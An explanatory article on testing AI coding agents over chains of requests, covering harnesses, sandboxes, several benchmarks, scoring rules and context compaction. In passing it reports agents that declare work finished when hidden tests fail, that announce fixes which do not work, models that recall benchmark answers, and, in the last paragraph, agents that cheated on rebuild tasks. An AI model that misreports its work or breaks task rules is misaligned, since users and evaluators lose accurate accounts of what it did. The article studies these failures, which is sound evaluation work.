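# Long-horizon evaluation of AI coding agents in code-editor sandboxes

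## What coding agents, editors and sandboxes are

A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits them and runs commands in a loop until it reports that a request is done. Programmers use these agents inside code editors, such as Cursor and Windsurf, or from a terminal, a text window for typing commands to a computer. The work rarely consists of a single instruction. A programmer asks for a feature, tries it, reports a fault and then asks for the next feature, and each request changes the same growing body of code.

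Long-horizon evaluation tests agents under those conditions. Researchers give an agent a series of requests, each starting from the code left by the previous one, and measure the effect on the project. They want to know whether the agent keeps track of existing requirements, repairs the bugs it makes, and reuses and reorganises its own code or just adds more. Most of these experiments use a simulated editor or a command-line agent rather than a commercial editor, so their results apply primarily to the environment that produced them.

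### How an agent handles one request

Suppose a user wants a small command-line program, `spend`, for tracking expenses. The user first asks for two commands, `add` to record an expense and `list` to show them all. The user also sets a rule for the whole project that no command may erase an entry unless the user confirms first. After the agent delivers this, the user asks for a `report` command that shows the total per category for a given month.

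The agent lists the files in the folder and opens the main file, `spend.py`, to see how `add` stores an entry. It writes a new function for the monthly totals and edits the part of the program that recognises commands. Then it runs `spend report 2026-10`. The program crashes because the new function looks for a field named `day`, but `add` saved it as `date`. The agent reads the error message, corrects the name, runs the command again and gets a plausible table of totals. It then tells the user that the report is ready. At this point only the agent has judged the work finished, and the totals could still be wrong.

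A language model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the actions the model writes (such as opening a file or running a command), and returns the output to the model as text. Cursor, Claude Code (Anthropic's command-line agent) and OpenHands (an open-source agent) each contain a harness. Two products that run the same model can behave differently because their harnesses differ.

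A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. `spend.py` fits easily, but larger projects do not, and the harness then matters a great deal. Understanding AI's *What I learned trying seven coding agents*, a hands-on comparison written before Cursor and Windsurf were renamed, describes how the website builder Bolt.new failed immediately on two large spreadsheets because they exceeded its limit. Other products could work with far more data than the window holds because they gave their models tools for searching files and opening only the relevant portions. Long conversations can also exceed the window, so many harnesses use compaction, which replaces the older part of the conversation with a summary, at the risk of losing a detail that matters later.

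The workspace is the set of files that the agent edits, and a session is one continuous conversation between user and agent. The workspace can outlast the session. If the user closes the session after the second request and opens a new one the next morning, `spend.py` is still in the workspace, but the conversation that contained the rule about erasing entries is gone. The agent can then learn of the rule only from the code or from a note that somebody left in the workspace. Editors support such notes through rules files. Cognition's *Devin Desktop FAQ*, the documentation of the editor formerly called Windsurf, lists several kinds, including `AGENTS.md`, and explains that a user can set some rules to apply to every request and others only to certain files or on demand. Aaron Votre, a software developer whom Understanding AI interviewed, kept a guidelines file of several hundred lines permanently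 in Claude Code's context window, and his team added to it after every mistake. That works, but it moves part of the remembering from the agent to the team, which makes it harder to judge what the agent can keep track of unaided.

To test an agent, researchers put the workspace into a sandbox, an isolated copy of a computer. The sandbox is usually a Docker container, a packaged environment with its own files and installed software. The agent can delete files or install programs there without harming anything outside, and every agent starts from an identical machine. Once the agent stops, the researchers run hidden tests, which are automatic checks of the program's behaviour that the agent cannot see. For `spend`, one hidden test might record three expenses, run `report` and check that the totals are right. Another might run `list`, which was not mentioned in the second request. If the agent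 changed the storage format for `report` and `list` now crashes, the project has a regression, meaning that something that worked earlier no longer does.

### Cursor and Windsurf

Both products are code editors with an agent built in. The user can browse and type code as in any editor, or write a request in ordinary language and watch the agent change the files. Both have changed owners and names, which makes the literature confusing in December 2026.

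Cursor announced in August 2026 that SpaceX had completed its acquisition of the company, at a price that Moon (2026), in *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*, put at $60 billion. On 30 November SpaceX renamed the product Grok Build, a name that now covers both the editor and SpaceX's own terminal tool. Both now run on Cursor's harness, according to AlternativeTo's *SpaceX rebrands Cursor as Grok Build* (2026). The terminal tool also accepts models from Anthropic and Google and several with downloadable weights. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), adds that the editor and users' existing agent sessions continue to work, and that a rewritten agent-management window lets users run dozens or even hundreds of agents side by side. Smith (2026), in the DevOps.com report *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build, and Agents Did the Heavy Lifting*, calls verification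 the emerging bottleneck of AI-powered development.

Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, owns the Windsurf editor. It acquired the editor along with its intellectual property, more than 350 business customers and most of the staff, according to the Chinese business site 虎嗅网's *Cognition AI完成超10亿美元融资，估值达260亿美元* (2026). On 2 June 2026, Cognition renamed the editor Devin Desktop, as it announced in *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* (2026). The update also brought a new built-in agent, Devin Local, which Cognition rewrote from scratch to succeed Windsurf's earlier agent, Cascade. A 2025 finding about "Windsurf" therefore concerns an agent that the editor no longer uses.

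Devin Desktop can also host agents from other companies, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Agent, through an open protocol that connects agents to editors. Knowing which editor was used therefore reveals little about what produced a result. Comparing two results requires knowing the model, the harness and the environment, and preferably the version of each.

### What a test of one isolated task leaves out

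For about a year and a half, SWE-bench Verified was the standard benchmark for coding agents, and it tested one task at a time. The original SWE-bench, from 2023, is built from resolved issues (bug reports and change requests) in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub, the largest public site for sharing code. The model receives the text of one issue and the project's code as it stood before the fix, and has to change the code to resolve the issue. The change is then checked with two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is properly fixed. The second passes both before and after the fix, and is there to catch changes that break working code. The model earns credit only if every test passes.

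Many of the original problems were vague or had unfair tests. OpenAI therefore had three software engineers review each of 1,699 problems, and in August 2024 it released the 500 it kept as SWE-bench Verified (OpenAI, *Introducing SWE-bench Verified*, 2024). Developers of leading models soon reported their scores on it at nearly every launch. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026, and *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

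One was the tests. OpenAI audited 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, with at least six engineers reviewing each, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required implementation details that the issue never mentioned. For example, the tests for one problem from the Python tool pylint imported a function named `get_annotation`, a name that did not appear in the issue, so a correct fix that used a different name crashed on import. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description left out. OpenAI had picked the 138 because models struggled with them, so the share of flawed problems among all 500 is presumably lower. Even so, 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark. A model without inside knowledge could therefore be expected to score at most about 84%, and the best published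 score was already 80.9%.

The other reason was that models had been trained on some of the answers. The 500 problems come from public code, which AI developers use to train models. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each problem over up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced the wording of one task and its exact fix from little more than the task's identification number. A rising score could therefore reflect better engineering or better recall.

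OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, with longer tasks, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. It reported that pass rates on the benchmark's public portion had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and its audit found that about 30% of the tasks were broken. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) argues from the two reversals that nobody should publish a leaderboard without a record of how its makers checked the tasks and what they did about leaks.

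Better tests and secret problems would fix these faults, but SWE-bench Verified would still not test long projects. Every problem begins with code that other people wrote and ends with the agent's first submission. The issue text is supposed to contain the whole requirement, so the agent has no earlier requests to remember. It may run its code and fix errors before submitting, but it never sees the hidden test results and never has to build the next feature on top of a bug it missed. The tests also check only behaviour, so an agent that copies a function instead of calling it gets full marks and never faces a later request that the duplication makes harder.

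The benchmark tests for regressions, but long-run reliability can't be calculated from the results because the risk of failure may change from one request to the next. Suppose an agent breaks something in 5% of its submissions. If each request carried the same independent risk, the agent would have a 0.95^20, or about 36%, chance of getting through 20 requests without breaking anything. But an early bug may corrupt everything after it, making later requests more likely to fail, or the agent may notice the damage at the next request and repair it. Researchers can only find out which happens by testing the agent on a chain, a series of requests in which each starts from the code left by the one before. The result also depends partly on how they score requests that follow a failure.

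### Three abilities to tell apart

Keeping state means that work on a later request respects everything that earlier requests established and that the user has not since changed. In the third request for `spend`, the user asks for an `import` command that reads a file from their bank. In the fourth, they ask for `clear`, which removes all entries of one month, and don't mention confirmation because they already covered it in the first request. If the agent has kept state, `spend clear 2026-10` asks before it erases anything. Erasing the October entries at once would satisfy the literal wording of the fourth request but violate the first. A hidden test can check this by running the command, answering no, and confirming that the entries are still there.

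The crash over `day` and `date` was easy to recover from because the error message named the missing field and appeared while the agent was still working. Suppose instead that `report` leaves out the last day of each month but doesn't crash. A week later, the user notices that a lunch on 31 October is missing from the October total and tells the agent. The user's message is an external check, meaning a judgment of the work that comes from outside the agent. A hidden test result that the researchers pass on to the agent would be another. The repair has succeeded if the October total now includes the lunch and the November total has not changed. An agent that announces a fix while the October total is still short has failed to repair the bug.

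Users of earlier agents were familiar with that second outcome. In the Understanding AI comparison, a tester built a website about car crashes purely by making requests. A single bug sometimes took five or ten rounds of complaint, with the agent apparently trying a different approach each time, and some bugs were never fixed. Windsurf added a menu for filtering crashes by severity but could not get the filter to work after several attempts. Cursor's first version of the site never finished loading, but Cursor repaired it. The comparison involved one person, one project and models that have long since been overtaken, so its ranking of products has only historical interest. It does show why a test has to continue after the first failure. Windsurf had a basic working site sooner than any other agent, so it would have looked better than Cursor if the tester had stopped at the first version.

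Reuse is harder to observe because it concerns how the code is organised, and the program may behave identically without it. When a user types `spend add 12.50 lunch`, the program has to convert the text "12.50" into 1,250 cents. Suppose the agent wrote a helper called `to_cents` for this, a small function that several parts of the program can call. The `import` command needs the same conversion for the amounts in the bank's file. A call to `to_cents` from `import` indicates success, while a second copy of the conversion inside `import` indicates failure. If the agent had originally written the conversion in the middle of `add`, it would do better to move it into a helper first and then call that helper from both places. This is refactoring, which means changing how code is organised without changing what it does.

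The hidden tests for the third request pass whether the agent wrote one helper or two copies of the code. The difference matters at the fifth request, when the user wants the program to accept amounts with a currency sign, such as "$12.50", wherever they occur. An agent with one helper makes one edit, but an agent with two copies has to change both, and if it misses the one in `import`, the bank file fails to load. Judging by the failed test alone, this looks like a lapse in keeping state, as if the agent had forgotten that `import` handles amounts too. To tell which ability was lacking, researchers have to look at the code and the order in which things went wrong. Testing for a function named `to_cents` would repeat the `get_annotation` mistake, because an agent that named its helper `parse_amount` and used it everywhere would fail.

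## How the test environment and the chain of requests are built

Testing these abilities requires an environment that resembles an editor and a series of requests that depend on one another. IDE-Bench and CursorBench, two benchmarks modelled on work in Cursor, provide the environment but give the agent one request at a time. Most benchmarks with a long series of requests run the agent in a plain container without an editor.

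### IDE-Bench

*IDE-Bench* (Mateega, Yang and colleagues, 2026) provides a harness that gives any language model 17 tools similar to those in Cursor and Windsurf. The model can list and read files, search the code, edit a file and run terminal commands. In web projects it can also send requests to the running application and query its database. Every tool call must include a short explanation, so that the researchers can compare what the model meant to do with what it did.

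The 80 tasks come from eight repositories (a project's files and their change history), ten from each. All eight were unpublished, which guards against the leaks that damaged SWE-bench Verified. They include a game engine, a network traffic analyser and a document translator. The tasks involve adding features, fixing bugs, refactoring and making code faster.

For each attempt, the harness starts a fresh Docker container and gives the model the task description. The model has up to 100 iterations, each a round of reasoning and tool use. It cannot open the tests or the reference solution. When the model stops or reaches the limit, the harness runs the tests, and the attempt succeeds only if all pass. Fifteen models made five attempts at every task, for a total of 6,000 runs.

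Mateega and colleagues report pass@1, the share of tasks solved in a single attempt, and pass@5, the share solved at least once in five attempts. To measure how much repeated runs differ, they compute the standard deviation of the share of tests passed across each task's five attempts, then average it over the tasks.

| Model | pass@1 | pass@5 | Spread between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87.5% | 88.75% | 0.045 |
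| GPT 5.2 | 85.0% | 95.0% | 0.092 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.75% | 86.25% | 0.027 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 55.0% | 80.0% | 0.191 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 35.0% | 67.5% | 0.257 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 31.25% | 71.25% | 0.323 |

The ranking of the top models means little, because the 2.5 points between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT 5.2 on the first attempt amount to two of the 80 tasks, and each score has a margin of error of more than seven points. The gap between the two pass columns is more informative. It shows that DeepSeek V3.2 could solve most of the tasks but usually failed on any given attempt.

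A model with a small spread can still be unreliable, though. On one task, in a repository called Event Callback System, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each passed 11 of 12 tests in all five attempts, so they failed the task every time. Mateega and colleagues call such results near misses and suggest that a developer might do better to correct them by hand than to start over. That is reasonable for a single task, but in a chain of requests the error stays in the code and the next request builds on it.

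The paper also proposes 85% on pass@5 as the threshold for a production-ready model, because models above it gain little from retries. This threshold seems too low, since GPT 5.1 Codex Max scores exactly 85% but failed about a quarter of its first attempts. Pass@5 also assumes that someone can recognise the good attempt and discard the other four. A developer working on a single copy of a project gets the first attempt, and unless they undo it, the second attempt starts from the code as the first one left it.

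More than half of the runs failed, and the researchers sorted the failures by applying fixed rules to the logs. A run can fall into several categories. The most common was premature editing, in 63.0% of failed runs, followed by thrashing in 28.2% and context loss in 27.6%. The names suggest a diagnosis, but the rules are crude:

- A run counts as premature editing if the agent read fewer than three different files before its first edit.
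- It counts as thrashing if the agent edited the same file more than four times.
- It counts as context loss if the agent read the same file more than five times.

An agent that rereads a file after changing it may be checking its work. Agents in this experiment did this often, with 55.9% of edits followed immediately by another read. Longer runs also have more chances to break the last two rules. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best first-attempt score, yet 74.6% of its failed runs met the rule for context loss. Its runs averaged 33.5 iterations, against 11.4 for Llama 4 Maverick, which solved almost nothing and seldom ran long enough to reread a file six times. The percentages also cover only failed runs. Without the same counts for successful runs, they cannot show that editing early causes failure.

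IDE-Bench cannot detect whether an agent loses track of a project between requests, which is different from what the benchmark calls "context loss". Every task gets a fresh container, so nothing the agent writes for one task carries over to the next, and no later request can expose what it forgot. The 15 models tested are also old by now, and none appears in Cursor's ranking for December 2026. IDE-Bench remains useful for its editor-like harness and its measurement of repeated runs, both of which a benchmark with chains of requests could adopt.

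### CursorBench

Cursor's internal benchmark uses the real product. For each task, according to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company sets up a codebase and an initial prompt, then runs the agent exactly as it would for a customer. The tasks come from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. According to the essay *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* (2026), a tool called Cursor Blame traces finished code back to the request that led to it, and the request and its solution become a task after some cleaning. Cursor replaces tasks every two to three months.

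These requests are much vaguer than those in public benchmarks. The median description has 390 characters, versus 1,185 to 3,055 in the public benchmarks that Cursor compared. The median solution changes 181 lines of code, versus 7 to 10. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier*, a Cursor engineer describes a task that consists of an error trace and the word "fix". In another, the user blames the wrong module, and the task tests whether the agent contradicts them.

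A task printed in the technical report illustrates the difficulty. An engineer complains that a program ended with the message that all three attempts at a job had failed, although the second and third had succeeded. The agent gets the code and server logs that contain irrelevant warnings. The engineer's code is correct, but esbuild, a tool that translates it into an older form of JavaScript, fails to clear the first attempt's error before the next attempt begins.

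Ordinary tests would not suit such open requests, since many different solutions can be right. Cursor therefore uses an AI agent to grade both correctness and code quality, including whether new code follows the project's existing abstractions. This criterion is directly relevant to the reuse of helpers, but outsiders cannot check how well the grader applies it because the tasks and solutions are private.

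On 1 December 2026, Cursor's table for version 4.1 had 53 entries, with most models listed several times at different effort settings. These are some of them:

| Model and effort setting | Score | Average cost per task | Steps per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon, extra high | 65.4% | $10.67 | 73 |
| Fable 5.2, max | 61.3% | $48.11 | 295 |
| Opus 5.5, max | 58.1% | $11.88 | 144 |
| Fable 5.2, low | 53.4% | $4.26 | 34 |
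| Haiku 5.5, max | 48.4% | $1.14 | 166 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 40.9% | $7.60 | 100 |

Fable 5.2 scored eight points higher at its highest effort setting than at its lowest, but cost eleven times as much. Cursor warns that small differences may be noise, and a comparison with version 4.0 supports the warning. Cursor changed only the instruction-following problems and the time limit between the two versions, yet the score of Sonnet 5.5 at high effort fell from 47.8% to 43.8%, while that of Gemini 4 Argon at high effort rose from 52.9% to 56.5%. A lead of two or three points is therefore weak evidence that one model is better than another.

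Larger revisions make scores from different versions incomparable. CursorBench 4.0 introduced what Cursor calls long-horizon problems. Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, scored 56.1% on version 3.2 and 27.7% on version 4.0, although the model hadn't changed. A CursorBench score is close to meaningless without a version number, and Anthropic published a score of 72.9% for Fable 5 without naming the version.

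Cursor has an obvious interest in the ranking. It sells access to Composer, uses CursorBench to follow the model's progress during training, and cited the results when it launched Composer 2. The figures in Cursor's report suggest how these ties can affect scores. Composer 2 is a further-trained version of the open model Kimi K2.5. The extra training raised its score by 25.3 points on CursorBench, 14.4 on Terminal-Bench (a benchmark of command-line tasks) and 8.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual. The larger gain on CursorBench is unsurprising, because Cursor trained the model in its own harness on problems meant to resemble its users' work. That gain may be real for Cursor users, but it is a poor guide to how the model would perform elsewhere.

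Cursor does not appear to rank its own models first. Its Composer 2.5 came 34th of 53 entries in the version 3.2 table, although independent tests by the firm Artificial Analysis placed it third among coding agents around its release, as *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports. The clearest known distortion involves Grok 4.5, a model from SpaceX, which now owns Cursor. Cursor disclosed that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally ended up in Grok 4.5's training data, giving the model an advantage of unknown size. Private tasks are safe from leaks only as long as the code behind them also stays private. The research group Epoch AI also lists CursorBench scores, but it copies them from Cursor's table rather than measuring them independently.

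Scores also depend on the harness as much as on the model. *When You Measure a Model's Coding Ability, What Are You Actually Measuring?* cites a test in which Opus 4.5 rose from 42% to 78% when the Princeton researcher Sayash Kapoor moved it from one harness to another. The effect was much smaller in a different comparison, where three commercial harnesses running the same model finished within 17 issues of one another out of 731. The benchmark StaminaBench measures the harness's effect over long chains of requests.

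CursorBench is realistic, but each task, as Cursor describes it, starts from one prompt. The long-horizon problems in version 4.0 cover refactoring, investigations and managing running jobs, and can take hundreds of steps. They do not include follow-up requests that would require the agent to return to its own code.

### What developers ask for in real sessions

In *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows*, Slinko, Golubev and Titov (2026) studied 4,782 sessions from the code editors of JetBrains, their employer, to find out how long a chain should be and what the requests should ask for. The sessions contain about 14,000 user messages. Half the sessions have a single message, a third have at least three, and about one in ten has eight or more.

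A language model sorted each message into one of 16 types. In the sessions with three or more messages, bug fixes made up 25.9% and new features 18.9%. The rest were requests to explain code, make a plan, review a change, reorganise something or run a command, and users moved back and forth between these types. In SWE-Bench Pro, features and bug fixes account for 93.8% of the tasks. The session percentages are approximate. When three different models classified the same 100 sessions, any two agreed on about 76% of the labels, and there were no human labels to check them against.

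Sessions collected from three other sources had a different mix again. In one, most messages were short commands to run something. Slinko and colleagues conclude that no benchmark can be realistic for everybody, and that its makers should say which users they have in mind and measure what those users do. They propose a score for how closely a benchmark matches such a target. It compares three distributions: the number of messages per session, the types of message, and which type follows which. Each comparison gives a similarity S between 0 and 1, where S is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a standard measure of how far two distributions differ. The total is

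100 × (S_length × S_type × S_transition)^(1/3).

Because the three values are multiplied, a complete mismatch in one makes the total zero. The original SWE-Bench Pro scores zero because all its tasks have one message, while the target sessions have at least three. To fix this, the team's SWE-TaskFlow rewrites existing tasks as conversations and keeps the original code and tests. A language model splits each issue into three messages that together contain all the original requirements and no new ones. This yields similarities of 0.491, 0.740 and 0.582, for a total of 59.6. Adding questions about the code raised the total to 77.8. The score measures only resemblance to real sessions, so a benchmark could score perfectly and still be far too easy.

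The team then ran 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks both whole and split into three messages, using four models in a simple command-line harness, with three runs for each condition. Splitting the tasks roughly doubled the cost. The success rate rose for some models and fell for others, mostly by no more than it varied between identical runs. The study has no significance tests, so a small effect in either direction is still possible. The results also call for caution because OpenAI found broken tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which may fail in either form.

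The pilot does not show that long projects are as easy as single tasks, because the agent has little time to be harmed by its own earlier mistakes. The three messages are pieces of one issue, the agent starts from code that other people wrote, the whole exchange fits in one session, and the main result comes from tests run after the last message. *Beyond Isolated Tasks*, a conference paper, comes closer to measuring the effect of earlier mistakes, with 168 tasks made from 963 successive changes to six Python projects. It reports that isolated tests overestimate agents by up to 20 percentage points because they hide the effect of past mistakes on later work. The two studies use different tasks and agents, so subtracting one result from the other would not be valid, but together they suggest that receiving instructions in pieces harms agents less than building on flawed code.

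### Where the requests come from

A chain needs requests that really depend on one another, and the history of an open-source project can supply them. The hard part is choosing how large each step should be. Deng and Chen argue in *EvoClaw* that a single commit is often too small and messy to serve as a goal, while a whole release combines so many changes that the dependencies among them are lost. For their benchmark, they group related commits into milestones, work out which milestones depend on which, and run the code to confirm that the order holds. Some of the chains cover as much as 750 days of a project's history.

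Requests taken from a project's history may not fit once the agent builds on its own code. The original developers wrote their third change for the program as it stood after their second, and by then an agent may have organised the same features quite differently. A request to "extend the `Ledger` class" makes no sense if the agent never wrote one. The safest requests describe behaviour that a user could observe. Tests should also avoid depending on how the code is organised. *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which mainly studies how code quality decays, uses tests that run the finished program from outside and never call its internal functions, so they can't fail an agent for naming a function differently.

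*Multi-step SWE* (2026) builds its 69 tasks, each 5 to 15 steps long, from more kinds of source: release histories, written specifications, reference implementations, and existing programs whose behaviour the agent has to reproduce. All of these define the correct behaviour before the test begins, so nobody has to interpret a vague request afterwards. This makes the scoring dependable but the requests somewhat less realistic. Cursor used one-word prompts instead, and therefore had to use an AI grader.

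### What carries over to the next request

After an agent finishes the `report` command for the expense program `spend`, the researchers can let it build `import` on its own version of the program, including the bug, or replace that version with a correct one written by somebody else. Replacing it makes the third request equally hard for every agent, so their work on `import` can be compared fairly. But it also removes the consequences of the agent's earlier work, which a long-horizon test is meant to measure.

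*ChainSWE* (2026), a benchmark of successive bug fixes, runs the same chains in three ways to separate these influences:

- In one version, the agent starts each bug from the project's official code, with all earlier bugs correctly fixed.
- In another, it keeps its own code from bug to bug, but each bug starts a new session.
- In the last, it keeps both its code and the conversation.

The bugs are the same in both versions, so if an agent does worse on its own code than on the official code, the loss comes from its earlier changes. Part of the gap may also arise because the official version includes the developers' tests for the earlier bugs, which an agent can run to check its work. Comparing the two versions that keep the agent's code shows whether the old conversation helps. It could well do harm, since it includes the agent's failed attempts as well as its discoveries.

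Agents also inherit bad code from others, a case that *SWE-Residual* (2026) isolates. One agent attempts a task, declares it complete and fails the hidden tests. A second agent then gets the same request but starts from the first one's leftovers instead of clean code, so any drop in its success rate comes from the starting point. For some tasks, the leftovers include installed software, changed settings and programs still running in the background. A sandbox that stays on through a whole chain of requests keeps these too, so a benchmark should specify whether it carries over only the project's files or the entire machine.

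Whether the session continues between requests affects how to interpret a failure. *FeatureArc* (2026) keeps one session and one workspace for the whole task, so the agent has received every earlier instruction in the same conversation, although compaction may have dropped some details. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) opens a fresh conversation for each of the 20 requests in a chain, and the agent finds only the code it committed earlier. The JetBrains figures suggest that 20 requests would be unusually many for one conversation. That number would not be unusual for a project, since a developer may return to the same code for months, and fresh conversations match that pattern better.

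Fresh sessions can make a test unfair. Neither `add` nor `list` erases anything, so their code gives no hint of the user's rule about confirmation. If nobody wrote the rule down and an agent in a new session builds a `clear` that erases entries without asking, the failure may reflect the missing note more than the agent's ability to read a project. The test's makers can repeat the rule in every request, put it in a rules file from the start, or tell the agent in the first session that later sessions will see only its files. In the last case they are testing whether the agent takes good notes, and they should say so. EvoCode-Bench is one of the benchmarks that test how well requirements persist over a chain of requests.

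### What the agent learns, and what happens after a failure

Hidden tests keep an agent from writing code that satisfies the tests and nothing else. In a chain of requests, the tests should also be cumulative. After the fourth request, for example, researchers should run the tests for all four, because otherwise they would miss any regression. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* runs the cumulative tests after every request and counts regressions separately from silent misses, in which the agent submits a new feature as finished but the feature fails its own tests. The tests run in a separate container, which receives only the code the agent commits, so the agent can't find them by searching its own machine.

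Cumulative tests need maintenance because users change their minds. For example, a hidden test for the first request might check that `spend add $12.50 lunch` produces an error message, because the program originally accepted only plain numbers. If the fifth request makes that command valid, the benchmark's makers have to retire the old test. Otherwise, every agent that implements the change correctly will appear to have caused a regression.

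Whether the agent is told the result matters just as much. *FeatureArc* and *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* both withhold it, and *BOBA* also doesn't tell the agent that more requests are coming. This tests whether an agent can tell on its own that its work is wrong, which it has to do when nobody is checking its work. An agent that does badly without feedback may do well with it, so results from one setup should not be used to predict performance in the other.

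Researchers also have to decide what happens after a failed request. They can stop the chain, which saves money and avoids requesting features that depend on broken code. They can replace the failed work with correct code, which lets them test every request but removes the effects of the failure on later ones. Or they can continue from the faulty code without telling the agent, as *FeatureArc* does. Only this last option can show whether an agent notices and repairs an old mistake unprompted. *FeatureArc* tests each stage separately and then runs another set of tests on the complete feature, which can detect a late repair.

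### One chain under three scores

Two benchmarks may run a chain in the same way but score it differently. For example, suppose an agent receives the five requests for `spend`, with cumulative tests, no feedback and no interruption. It completes the first request, `add` and `list`, correctly. In the second, its `report` command leaves out the last day of each month and fails its tests. In the third, `import` works, but `report` is still wrong. While testing `clear 2026-10` for the fourth, the agent notices that an entry for 31 October remains. It traces the fault to the helper that selects a month's entries, which `report` also calls, and fixes the helper. Both commands now work, and the fifth request succeeds.

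| Request | New tests | Earlier tests | Strict | Isolated | Fail-stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. `add` and `list` | pass | none yet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2. `report` | fail | pass | 0 | 0 | 0, chain ends |
| 3. `import` | pass | fail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4. `clear` | pass | pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5. Currency signs | pass | pass | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Score** | | | **3/5** | **4/5** | **1/5** |

The strict score gives credit for a request only if all current and earlier requirements hold. The isolated score checks only the new requirements. Under fail-stop scoring, the chain ends at the first failed request, and all later requests earn nothing. For the same work, the fail-stop score can't exceed the strict score, and the strict score can't exceed the isolated score, because strict scoring adds a condition to isolated scoring and fail-stop scoring adds another. *SlopCodeBench* reports both strict and isolated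 results, and if an agent crashes partway through, it gives the remaining requests zero for correctness.

The strict score of 3/5 best describes what the user had, which was a fully working program after three of the five requests. But it doesn't show how many mistakes the agent made. Two requests count as failures because of one bug, and the work on `import` was faultless. The longer a bug remains, the more it lowers the strict score, so a single error in the first request, if left unfixed, brings the score to 0/5 however good the rest of the work is.

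The isolated score comes closer to counting the agent's separate failures to deliver new functionality. It would be 4/5 whether the agent repaired `report` at the fourth request or never did. It also doesn't count regressions, so an agent could break an old command with every new one it adds and still score 5/5.

Fail-stop scoring leaves out everything after `report`, including the repair. The agent gets the same 1/5 as one that would have wrecked the program at the third request. The score also depends heavily on where the error occurs, since an equally serious bug in the fifth request would have left it at 4/5. Fail-stop is still the right measure of how far an agent gets before a person has to step in.

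The differences between scores can be as useful as the scores themselves. If the agent had written the month selection twice, once in `report` and once in `clear`, with the same fault in both, it would have corrected only the copy in `clear` at the fourth request. The isolated score would still be 4/5 and the fail-stop score 1/5, but the strict score would fall from 3/5 to 1/5. A wide gap between isolated and strict results indicates that old faults are persisting or that new work is breaking old features. An evaluator then has to read the code to find out which is happening and whether duplication is the cause.

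The original chain gets different results under other scoring rules. *Multi-step SWE* counts a task as solved only if every step receives full credit, so this chain would get no credit. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* counts a chain as complete if the final program passes all the tests, which this one does. Used alone, that measure would not count the weeks in which the user had wrong monthly totals, and it would favour an agent that left every repair to the end. *BOBA* therefore also reports "strict pass@1", which is different from the strict score in the table. It requires every request to succeed at its own step, with no regressions. The agent would fail this measure, but it would have no regressions, because `report` had never worked and so could not stop working.

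Partial credit also changes which system ranks first. Deng and Chen measure how much of the new functionality an agent adds at each milestone and how much of the old it preserves, then combine the two into a score that penalises neglect of either. When the benchmark was released, Claude Opus 4.6 in OpenHands had the highest combined score, at 38.03%, while Gemini 3 Pro in Google's command-line agent fully resolved the largest share of milestones, at 13.37%.

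## Keeping track of requirements and project state

An agent that builds `clear` for `spend` can know about the confirmation rule only if the rule is still in the program's files, the conversation, a compaction summary or a written note. Each loses different information, so a test of an agent's "memory" means little unless readers know which of these the agent had.

### Files and the conversation

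Files outlast both compaction and the session, but code records what a program does and seldom why. *Coding Agent Memory Post-Training II* (2026), a study of agents that use files as memory, explains that after a bug fix, the edited code preserves the attempted repair, while notes can preserve the reason for choosing it, the alternatives that failed and the tests still to run. Outdated code also stays in the files, so if the user withdraws a requirement and the agent adds new code without removing the old, a later session finds both and may not be able to tell which one the user wants.

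The conversation lasts no longer than the session, but it contains the user's own words in order, so it shows when a later instruction replaced an earlier one.

### What compaction loses

Compaction must select what to keep before anyone knows what the next request will need. *KVMem* (2026) states the problem formally. Because a summary is shorter than the conversation, two different conversations H₁ and H₂ can produce the same summary, C(H₁) = C(H₂). If the user required confirmation in H₁ but not in H₂, an agent with only the summary cannot tell whether it needs to ask for confirmation.

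In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) measured how compaction affects scores in OpenCode, an open-source harness. They forced compaction at thresholds between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens on tasks that included reproducing research papers and rebuilding command-line programs from scratch. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, whose context windows hold about a million tokens, scored about the same at every threshold. GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model with a smaller window, fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 on the paper-reproduction tasks when compaction came earliest.

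Although the scores stayed stable, the summaries lost some of the task's rules. The instructions for rebuilding a program contained three: don't copy the original, don't use the internet, and write an original implementation. On average, the first summary left out 0.92 of these rules and the tenth left out 1.93, even though the harness explicitly instructed models to keep constraints. Each new summary drew on the previous one, so a rule that had been left out rarely reappeared. Models differed widely, from 0.51 missing rules per summary for Opus 4.6 to 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The missing rules do not explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first summary was written.

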